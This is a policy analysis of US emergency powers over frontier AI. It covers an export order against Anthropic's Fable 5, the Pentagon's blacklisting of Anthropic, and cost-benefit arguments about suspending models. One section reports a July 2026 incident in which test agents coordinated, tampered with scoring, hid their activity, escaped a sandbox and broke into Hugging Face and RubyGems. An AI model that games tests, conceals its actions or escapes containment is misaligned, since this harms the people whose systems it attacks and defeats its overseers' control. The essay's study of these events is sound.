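Before the letter surfaced, Just Security and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, both correctly guessed that Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence agencies of certain countries, including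 China and Russia.

For the order to reach ordinary users, the government needs an argument like this:

1. Fable 5 is "technology" within the meaning of the export rules.
2. A company that lets a foreigner use the model releases that technology to the foreigner.
3. Releasing technology to a foreigner is an export, even if it happens in California.
4. So the department may require a licence before any foreigner uses the model.

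The third premise is an established rule, which lawyers call the deemed-export rule. The first two are both doubtful.

The export rules define technology as information that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. Drawings for a missile engine are technology because people need them to build the engine. Lutnick did not identify an item that anyone needs Fable 5 to develop, produce or use. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

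Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control. A model's weights fit the definition best, because anyone who has them can run a copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks Fable 5 a question, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign employees, perhaps including people it needed to fix the flaw.

The government might instead want to control dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Such an answer could well count as information needed to make a controlled item. But this would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagree about whether they can.

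The order also appeared to cover any use of the running model, and here the second premise is very doubtful. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, the Commerce Department said that using software over the internet is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred. A foreigner who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but not the weights or the code.

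The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a vast number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model, selling answers may release the technology after all.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers this well. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to an approximation of its source code, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly exempts finished programs. If the possibility of such laborious copying doesn't make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make giving access to a chatbot one. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, which would justify limiting heavy users but hardly justify barring a Canadian who wants help with a spreadsheet.

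The order's breadth raises two further problems. The military-intelligence regulation applies to a short list of countries, but Lutnick barred foreigners of every nationality. And in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Critics infer that the department lacked this authority in June. Legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, which weakens the inference, but it is consistent with the department's published opinions.

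Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the department, who went further and wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". The critics' legal argument seems stronger, at least about ordinary users.

No judge has ruled on the order. Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have a federal court in Washington cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The department therefore still claims the power. Kessler told Congress that companies that ignore the voluntary scheme now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination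 of the models".

### Borrowed powers and their limits

Export law is one of several older laws that a president might use against an AI company. Critics worry about using any of them this way, for the same reasons they distrust state disaster laws written for floods.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, allocate scarce materials and collect information about industry. President Biden relied on it for the reporting rules in his 2023 order on AI. Congress wrote the Act to get companies to make things, so it is poorly suited to a shutdown. A government might still try to stop a training run by allocating the chips to someone else.

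The Harvard Law Review essay considers the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute, an even weaker basis for the Fable order than export law. Once a president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the act allows the government to block a wide range of dealings with foreigners, and sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act exempts "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. An existing emergency over information technology also gives the order little support, because President Trump declared it in 2019 to keep foreign equipment out of American networks.

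Since 1952, the main constitutional limit on such improvisation has been *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no power to do this. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them.

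Lawyers still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president has the most power when Congress has authorised the action and the least when Congress has opposed it. When Congress has done neither, the president's power is uncertain and depends on the circumstances. In Truman's case, Congress had considered in 1947 whether to let presidents seize factories during strikes and had decided against it.

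The government would cite the Export Control Reform Act to place the Fable order in Jackson's strongest category. If that Act doesn't cover remote use, the order falls into his uncertain category, because one chamber of Congress has voted to grant the power and the other has not refused it. *Youngstown* would therefore help Anthropic less than it helped the steel companies. It would help more under a statute like the FRONTIER Act, which makes its own procedure the only federal way to impose such a restriction, because a president who bypassed that procedure would be defying Congress.

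The Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 gives critics of the order some support, but less than they might hope. The sanctions statute allows a president to "regulate" imports in an emergency, and the Court held that this word does not include the power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts noted that no president had claimed such a power in the statute's half-century. A company could make the same point about the Fable order, which was the first of its kind and contradicted the department's own advice.

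However, the tariff case was about the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. Stopping foreigners from obtaining something is much closer to what sanctions and export laws are for. A judge could accept the whole tariff ruling and still let a commerce secretary keep a dangerous model away from foreign users, if using the model counted as an export.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

Many people doubted the official reason for the Fable order because the government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had wanted the company's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* explains.

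On 27 February 2026, after negotiations failed, the government announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" to national security. It also ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed the formal determination on 3 March. He relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

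Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) opens by calling the government's record of its reasons "slim". She found that the government had retaliated against the company, denied it due process and violated the first statute. She rejected Anthropic's claim about the separation of powers. On 25 September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute.

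| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The missing procedure | A denial of due process | A harmless error |
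| Position in late November 2026 | Designation blocked by a permanent injunction | Designation in force |

The Washington judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that satisfied them. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this statute, too, required malicious intent.

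On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

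Critics see the dispute as proof that officials can use security powers to punish a company for its policies. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that its ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, also sided with Anthropic in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

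The government's defenders fairly point out that an army has to know the equipment it buys will work, and that a supplier creates some doubt about this if it reserves the right to object to lawful operations. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave this concern too little weight, though he agreed with her that national security cannot be "a phrase that ends judicial review". Few people could have complained if the Pentagon had simply stopped buying Claude.

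But this defence does not cover the government's other actions. Claude's reliability in combat has no bearing on whether a company that makes boots for the army may use it to write invoices. The ban on unrelated business looks much more like a penalty than a precaution, and critics of AI emergency powers should emphasise it.

The dispute is weaker evidence about the motive for the Fable order. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar capabilities. But it soon asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as DW reported, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. Both actions count against a retaliatory motive. Still, Anthropic had to take Fable offline worldwide while its main rival received a request, and without the department's assessment, nobody outside the government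 can tell whether the difference in treatment was fair.

### Two opposite lessons

Critics see the Fable order as an example of how an AI emergency power works in practice. One official acted without a hearing or a published reason, and the company had to comply within hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. On this view, anyone who expects officials to use an AI kill switch openly and sparingly has to explain their conduct in this first case.

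Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, draws the opposite conclusion. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he declines to judge whether the order was wise, because that depends on whom one believes about the flaw. Even if it was wise, he thinks there is a serious problem: the government was apparently taken by surprise and had to piece together a response from laws that weren't designed for AI, with no due process for the company. He argues, in effect, that officials who believe a model is dangerous will act, and that if no statute fits, they will stretch one that doesn't. Congress should therefore give them one that fits, with standards and safeguards.

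Rozenshtein agrees that Congress will have to provide "meaningful standards and a defined process", and so does Anthropic. On the night its models went offline, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and clear.

There is now some evidence for the first two steps. Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in 2024 that a president would shut down a dangerous system whether or not a law allowed it, and in June an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone did something close to that. Critics who oppose every kill-switch bill can't assume that blocking those bills would leave the government unable to shut down an AI system.

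The third step is harder. The draft bill Bullock discusses, the Great American AI Act, includes audits, incident reports and $100 million a year for the government's testing centre. None of the provisions he describes would let an official suspend a model, so a commerce secretary facing a similar case might still use export law. Bullock wants stronger federal powers than the draft contains. He also argues that the government needs time to build expertise, which would help it respond less clumsily. That is sensible, but Anthropic says the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the order came three days after launch.

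A statute granting emergency powers might not have changed the outcome much. The Fable controls lasted well under 45 days, the limit for a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, so they could have ended before a judge reviewed the evidence. But Anthropic would have had a right to a hearing, and Congress would not have had to rely on Bloomberg for a copy of the order.

The Pentagon cases are probably the best evidence on whether a statute restrains officials. Hegseth didn't follow the procedure that one statute required before excluding a supplier, and the appeals court called the failure harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In the California case, the word "adversary" did restrain him, because it limited whom the other statute covered. If that pattern holds, a narrow trigger protects a company better than a list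 of procedural steps. The full appeals court may yet decide that the steps matter too.

The Fable order cannot settle whether officials should have the power to suspend a model, because the answer depends partly on how dangerous Fable was, and the government has not released its evidence. The order also cannot show that a new statute would have replaced improvised orders like this one. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", and an official who is content with private letters would have good reason to keep sending them.

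To stop the improvisation, Congress would have to specify in export law whether using a hosted model is an export. The Remote Access Security Act is the bill that comes closest to doing so, and it would settle the question largely in the government's favour.

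## Whether the evidence justifies an emergency

The commerce secretary never published his assessment of Claude Fable 5, so outsiders cannot tell whether that model was dangerous enough to suspend. They can better judge whether frontier AI in general has become an emergency, because a good deal of evidence came out in the second half of 2026.

### Three kinds of doubt

Someone who doubts that AI is an emergency may hold any of these views:

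- AI poses no catastrophic risk.
- AI may pose a catastrophic risk, but nobody has proved it.
- AI does pose a catastrophic risk, but the catastrophe is not close.

Only the view that catastrophe is not close bears directly on emergency powers. Someone who sees no catastrophic risk at all has a reason to oppose every law meant to prevent a catastrophe, including those that require audits and incident reports. Lack of proof doesn't settle much either, because officials in an emergency rarely have proof. They evacuate the valley below a cracked dam while the dam is still standing. But if engineers expect the dam to hold for ten years, the government can repair it through ordinary procedures without evacuating anyone.

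Doubts about timing are a good reason not to declare an emergency today, as Senator Sanders did in his December speech, but a much weaker reason not to have a power ready. A town sets up its fire brigade before anything is burning. A critic who wants no power at all needs a further argument, for instance that officials would misuse it.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against alarm in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish between inventing a new AI method, building products with it and getting people to adopt those products. Different things limit the speed of each step. A hospital cannot use a new model until somebody has built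 suitable software, the staff have changed how they work and the regulator is satisfied.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large effects to arrive over decades, with people in control throughout, though they offer this as a median forecast, not a certainty. They also warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

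In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the claim about slow adoption, citing a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. The criticism is fair, but it matters less to emergency powers than it seems to. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, slow adoption was never their answer to deliberate misuse, because a criminal doesn't have to retrain a hospital's staff before attacking it. Their argument about slow adoption therefore doesn't support people who cite their work to show that no AI-assisted attack is near.

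To deal with misuse, some opponents of emergency powers rely on resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main example is software that automatically hunts for security holes. Such tools have outperformed human experts for years and anyone can download them, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. In biology, an attacker with a good chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A government can screen orders for synthetic DNA regardless of which model the attacker used, or whether they used one at all.

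Some opponents of emergency powers admit that attackers briefly had a huge advantage on the early internet, when fifteen-year-olds took down leading shopping sites. Supporters could reply that a temporary order would be useful in just such a period.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions can hold for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, but AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they think rivals can match the most advanced models within months. To restrict a capability permanently, a government would need more and more control over research. If a restriction can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, they would rather put the effort into defences.

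This objection is strong against a permanent ban but much weaker against a 90-day suspension, which is only meant to give defenders time. Those who raise it accept that limiting access might help in the short run, so the remaining dispute is over what defenders would do with that time. Their own diagnosis is discouraging, because they blame the lack of investment in resilience on a federal government that struggles to pass laws, provide funding and get its agencies to cooperate. If nobody repairs the hospitals' computers during the suspension, it will have achieved very little.

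They also judge how extraordinary a measure is by whether it acts on a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government. The more of these features it has, the more justification it needs. By this standard, an order against a model that has already broken into another company's computers is fairly mild, because the harm has happened and the developer is responsible for it. An order to withhold a new model because strangers might misuse it is much harder to justify. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue both orders on the same finding.

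### Superintelligence and false alarms

A veteran of the computer industry, writing in Persuasion, comes closer to denying the catastrophic risk altogether. The writer was responding to Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, who had called for a treaty banning superintelligence. The writer argues that intelligence is a loose collection of skills, so it makes little sense to say that machines will exceed ours. Programs that write programs, the writer adds, are as old as the first high-level computer languages, and no process of improvement goes on forever, because nearly everything reaches an equilibrium.

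The equilibrium argument proves less than its proponents claim, since improvement can level off after AI systems have become dangerous. Airliners stopped getting faster decades ago, but by then they could already cross an ocean in a few hours. An AI system also doesn't need general intelligence, however one measures it, to break into a bank's computers.

The essay's best point is that the same AI that could design a deadly virus might also design the vaccine, so forbidding the technology could leave people less safe. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban on superintelligence, but a weak one to suspending a single model, since other models could still work on vaccines. The writer also accepts that AI can be dangerous, and wants independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems. An approval requirement would bind developers all the time, so in this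 respect the writer, though a sceptic, is asking for more than most kill-switch bills require.

In a December 2026 reply to Sanders, the Cato Institute warned that people who hear the word "emergency" too early will not listen when a real one arrives. It accepts that a real AI emergency could come, such as a widespread cyberattack. As past false alarms, it cites the Y2K computer bug and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019 for fear of misuse and that now looks basic.

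Y2K is a poor example of a false alarm, because programmers spent years repairing old software before the year 2000, and their work may be why so little went wrong. GPT-2 is a better example, because OpenAI eventually released the full model and no disaster followed. But that alarm did little harm, since it only delayed one company's product by some months. It also doesn't appear to have made the public dismiss later warnings, judging by the 2026 polling on whether AI could destroy humanity.

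The argument that false alarms lead people to ignore or resist later ones is more convincing for orders than for speeches. A nurse whose monitor beeps all night for no reason begins to ignore it. Similarly, a company that has lost weeks of sales to several mistaken orders will fight the next one in court, even though that one may be justified.

### What happened in July

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Agents are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human help. OpenAI had put them in sandboxes, or closed-off test environments, and expected each to work alone. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, later reviewed the records, and The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* summarises their findings. Some of the tasks were practically impossible. The agents found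 a way to communicate, divided up the work and looked for other ways to satisfy the test, including interfering with the scoring and hiding some of their activity.

According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, which stores software components. They had already compromised Artifactory once, causing an outage in early July. After escaping, they broke into Hugging Face using credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed. An unreleased research model did most of this. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that about 1,200 agents took part and posted tens of thousands of messages on boards they had built for themselves.

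The break-out happened between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reportedly did not know about it until Hugging Face described the attack on its blog on 16 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

The agents showed serious skill in the attack. Hugging Face's engineers, quoted in Willison (2026), thought that a human attacker could have found and used the same exploits. Agents, however, could try far more routes into a system and replace a failed one much faster. Supporters of emergency powers can reasonably say that this danger is already present, because the model exists. But the attack doesn't show whether agents can make a pathogen, or keep running long after people have noticed them and started to shut them down.

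**Intent.** The agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism, gives a plausible explanation. Training had rewarded the models for undetected cheating, so they learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, and deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. None of this involves a wish to harm anyone, but that is only partly reassuring, because an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers to get a better score could still stop the equipment from working.

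The agents gained permission to change a small set of repositories, where programmers keep their code. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* distinguishes this permission from an unauthorised change that shipped, which Hugging Face says it did not find. The permission is the worrying part, since developers download software from Hugging Face and could have unknowingly spread a poisoned file. Still, the known damage is nowhere near the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars, let alone a threat to civilisation.

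There have been other incidents besides the one in July. The Nation reports that Anthropic has disclosed four break-ins by its agents and Meta one, and that OpenAI's agents also hacked a German wiki and attacked RubyGems, a code library that much of the software industry uses. Researchers said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". Whoever is right, agents at three companies have now broken into other people's systems, so it's hard to treat July as an isolated accident at one careless company.

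### How the sceptics answered

Many sceptics objected first to the language used to describe the agents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides more important issues. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) accuses commentators of repeating what amounts to advertising for OpenAI, since talk of unstoppable agents makes its product sound powerful. He argues that the agents were doing what their training and instructions led them to do, in an environment that OpenAI had failed to secure.

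Higgins also points out that METR's review did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The safeguards may have been weak, which would make the escape less impressive than it sounded. But the breach may also have been wider than anyone outside OpenAI knows, so this gap in the evidence does not favour the sceptics in particular.

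Security specialists largely agree with him about the cause. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* attributes the incident to poor governance. Recorded Future sells advice on security threats, so it has some interest in describing the problem as one that good security can solve. If the specialists are right, the obvious remedy is ordinary regulation, in the form of compulsory security standards and liability, and an emergency order would be a clumsy way to make companies improve their security.

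An article in Breakthrough Journal points out that every prominent incident involved models in training, under tests designed to push them to their limits. It compares these tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something breaks. The comparison fits OpenAI's July test less well, because that test affected someone outside the company. Engineers learn a lot from such failures, but the people exposed to them can fairly ask why this one wasn't contained.

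Narayanan and Kapoor took longer to respond. In September they admitted several mistakes in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an article of more than 13,000 words on the incidents. They had paid too little attention to what could go wrong while a company was still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, so the speed of progress in hacking surprised them.

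Narayanan and Kapoor think much of their view still holds after the July attack. They had predicted continuity, meaning that dangerous behaviour would show up in small ways before it did great harm, and the agents in the attack did become widely known while they were still bad at covering their tracks. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in AI control, which means safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do even if it misbehaves. They say known methods of control would have prevented the July attack, though nobody can be sure those methods will keep up with better agents.

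The best-known sceptics no longer say that the danger from hacking is far off, which is a bigger change than their title suggests. They now write that agents may soon make cyberattacks widespread and that "urgent action is warranted", but they still disagree with supporters of emergency powers about the remedy.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, draws the most alarming conclusion. The Nation quotes her as writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". It is unclear what the percentage measures, and trying to get a better test score is some way from trying to take over the world. But the sceptics haven't answered another of her points well. She argues that there may never be another warning this clear, because future agents may hide their tracks better and companies may conceal problems. The incidents people have noticed don't show how many others went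 unseen. This weakens the evidence for continuity, although it isn't evidence of a hidden catastrophe.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, take a sensible middle position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find it unclear how far automating AI research will create severe risks, but they think some preparation is warranted, partly because the possibilities are so serious. The incidents support preparing, and they support a narrow power to stop a company's agents while they are breaking into other people's systems. They don't support a general emergency over AI, because the evidence that harm is close concerns hacking and has little bearing on pathogens or superintelligence.

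Even a narrow power might have made no difference in July. If OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped, no official could have known either. By 16 July the attack was over, so an order could only have helped to prevent another one.

### When an order is worth its cost

Economists would judge an order by comparing what it costs with the harm it can be expected to prevent. In its simplest form, the order is worth issuing if

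*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *L* is the loss if it is real and nobody acts, *e* is the share of that loss the order would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the order itself.

In a hypothetical case, officials suspect that a model would help criminals attack hospitals and banks, causing $10 billion in losses. Suspending the model would cost its developer and customers $500 million and prevent only half the losses, because the criminals have other tools. If the threat is real, suspension would prevent $5 billion in losses. It is therefore worth the cost if the probability of a real threat is at least 10 percent.

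| Probability that the threat is real | Expected loss prevented | Net result of the order | False orders for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.5 billion | $2 billion gain | 1 |
| 10% | $0.5 billion | Breaks even | 9 |
| 2% | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion loss | 49 |

At a probability of 2 percent, a government that issued fifty such orders would expect to be wrong forty-nine times, and it would spend $25 billion to save $5 billion. At the break-even point, it would still be wrong nine times out of ten. A high number of false alarms may therefore mean only that the threatened loss is large compared with the cost of an order, not that the power is unjustified, as critics who count false alarms sometimes assume.

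The sceptics dispute different terms in the calculation. The Persuasion article argues that *p* is tiny, at least for superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly doubt *e*, because rivals soon catch up with any model a government suspends. Cato would say that supporters leave things out of *C*.

Cato has a point about *C*. If each false order also did $0.5 billion of damage by making people ignore later warnings, the threat would have to be about 18 percent likely to justify an order. A full account of costs would also include the loss of the benefits the model was providing. Cato mentions AI systems that spot worksite hazards and identify cooling towers likely to harbour Legionnaires' disease.

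Restrictions can weaken the defence against the threat they are meant to stop. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that when Hugging Face was under attack, it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. The Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release.

Timing affects *e*, because the order should get credit only for harm that slower methods would not have prevented. An order against a harm two years away would therefore add almost nothing. The view that catastrophe is not close thus weakens the case for an order more than general doubt about whether the risk is proved does.

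Supporters have a good answer to the problem of the forty-nine false orders, which is to keep them short. Suppose officials can suspend the model for a few days at a cost of $50 million, and tests during those days will reliably show whether the threat is real. They lift the order if it isn't, so only a real threat leads to the full $0.5 billion suspension. On these figures, a brief order is worth its cost when the probability of a real threat is just over 1 percent, so a 2 percent threat would justify one even though it did not justify a full order. Real tests are less reliable, and officials embarrassed by a false alarm may be slow to lift an order, but the example suggests that 45 days is a long time for a provisional suspension if testers can finish in five.

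The calculation also raises a problem for the FRONTIER Act. At the same cost and effectiveness, an order against a threat that just met the bill's billion-dollar threshold would at best break even, and only if the threat were certain. A Secretary who wanted orders to be worth their cost would often have to decline to use the power when the law allowed it.

### Losses too large for the sum

The order is justified at a much lower probability if the harm is extinction. US government agencies commonly value an American life at about $10 million when deciding how much to spend on safety. At that rate, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. If that figure replaces the $10 billion in the invented case, the order is worth issuing when the chance of extinction is greater than about one in 3.4 million. Counting foreigners or future generations would lower the threshold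 further.

Nobody can tell whether the chance that a particular model will end humanity is one in a million or one in a billion. Experts disagree widely even about the risk from AI in general. New Humanist reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10 percent within 30 years if governments do not regulate AI strongly, while Yann LeCun thinks it is lower than the odds of an asteroid strike. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate was 5 percent over a century. Allowing officials to act on a one-in-3.4-million chance would therefore let them suspend any frontier model whenever they like.

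The argument that even a tiny chance of extinction justifies suspending AI development can also be used against a suspension. If AI has a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity from a pandemic, the same reasoning forbids the suspension. Because the argument can justify both the order and a ban on it, it is of little use to the person deciding whether to sign.

A better reply to the extinction argument is that one order may hardly change the risk. Spread evenly over a century, a 5 percent risk comes to about one in 8,000 for any three months. Even then, a three-month suspension costing $0.5 billion would be worthwhile if it removed just over a thousandth of that risk. But if several companies are building similar models, suspending one of them might not reduce the risk at all, and might increase it if a more careless rival took the lead. Supporters therefore have to explain how an order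 against a particular company would make extinction less likely, not just how great the loss would be.

An article in Breakthrough Journal proposes leaving extinction out and concentrating on catastrophes that could happen in a known way. It objects to a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war on the grounds that there are too few usable warheads, even though such a war might kill hundreds of millions of people. Officials do not need a threat to everyone's survival before they act. The article's approach gives up some protection against unforeseen dangers, but it defines a loss that a judge could examine.

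Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar view, even though they take catastrophic risk very seriously. Longtermists hold that the welfare of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions today. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that one prominent longtermist argument goes too far, because it would have governments reduce the risk of extinction even if people alive now had to make extreme sacrifices, and democratic governments cannot act on that. They say standard cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

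### Charles Jones on AI risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has quantified the tradeoffs in stopping AI and in making it safer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), he imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a fixed chance of killing everyone each year it runs. Society has to decide how long to run it.

His rule is to keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six years of average consumption. If growth is 10 percent a year and the yearly risk is 1 percent, the ratio is 10, so under his rule society should start using the AI. If the risk is 2 percent, the ratio is 5, which is below six, so society should switch the AI off at once.

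If running the AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, how long society should run it depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. On one common assumption, society should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. On another, under which money loses its value faster, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. Jones finds that much larger risks could be acceptable if AI also reduced deaths from other causes, since people would be accepting the risk in exchange for longer lives.

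Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", and doubling the yearly risk in his model cuts the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero. Nobody can measure the yearly risk of extinction that precisely, so a commerce secretary can't use the model to decide whether to stop a company. But it explains why two people who agree about the danger may disagree about stopping. One may care more about becoming rich, perhaps because they are poor.

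In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers how much to spend on reducing the risk if AI goes ahead anyway. He again values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Because spending will not remove the whole risk, he adjusts for how well it works. In the baseline, he assumes that there is a 1 percent risk over ten years, that half of it is removable, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part.

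| Assumptions | Share of GDP worth spending each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The welfare of one future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, still counting only people alive today. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in almost two-thirds of the runs, but zero in a third. The best level is zero when the risk is very small or when spending does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, it would be zero if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

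A sceptic can accept Jones's mathematics and still refuse to pay. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even with the 1 percent probabilities it uses to represent LeCun's view. But LeCun has put the risk well below 1 percent. Whether the figure is 1 percent or a tenth of that matters a great deal, and economics can't determine which is right.

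For people who think the risk is around 1 percent, Jones's result supports an emergency order only if the order works and is a better use of the money than the alternatives. His average of 8.1 percent of American output, roughly $2.3 trillion a year, is far more than the $0.5 billion cost of a suspension, but it is an estimate of what society should spend on measures that work. Half a billion dollars would pay for five years of the government testing centre, at the $100 million a year that the Great American AI Act proposes. Officials may still prefer the order, because the developer and its customers bear the cost of a suspension, whereas Congress would have to fund a testing centre.

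## Whether emergency rules protect the largest AI companies

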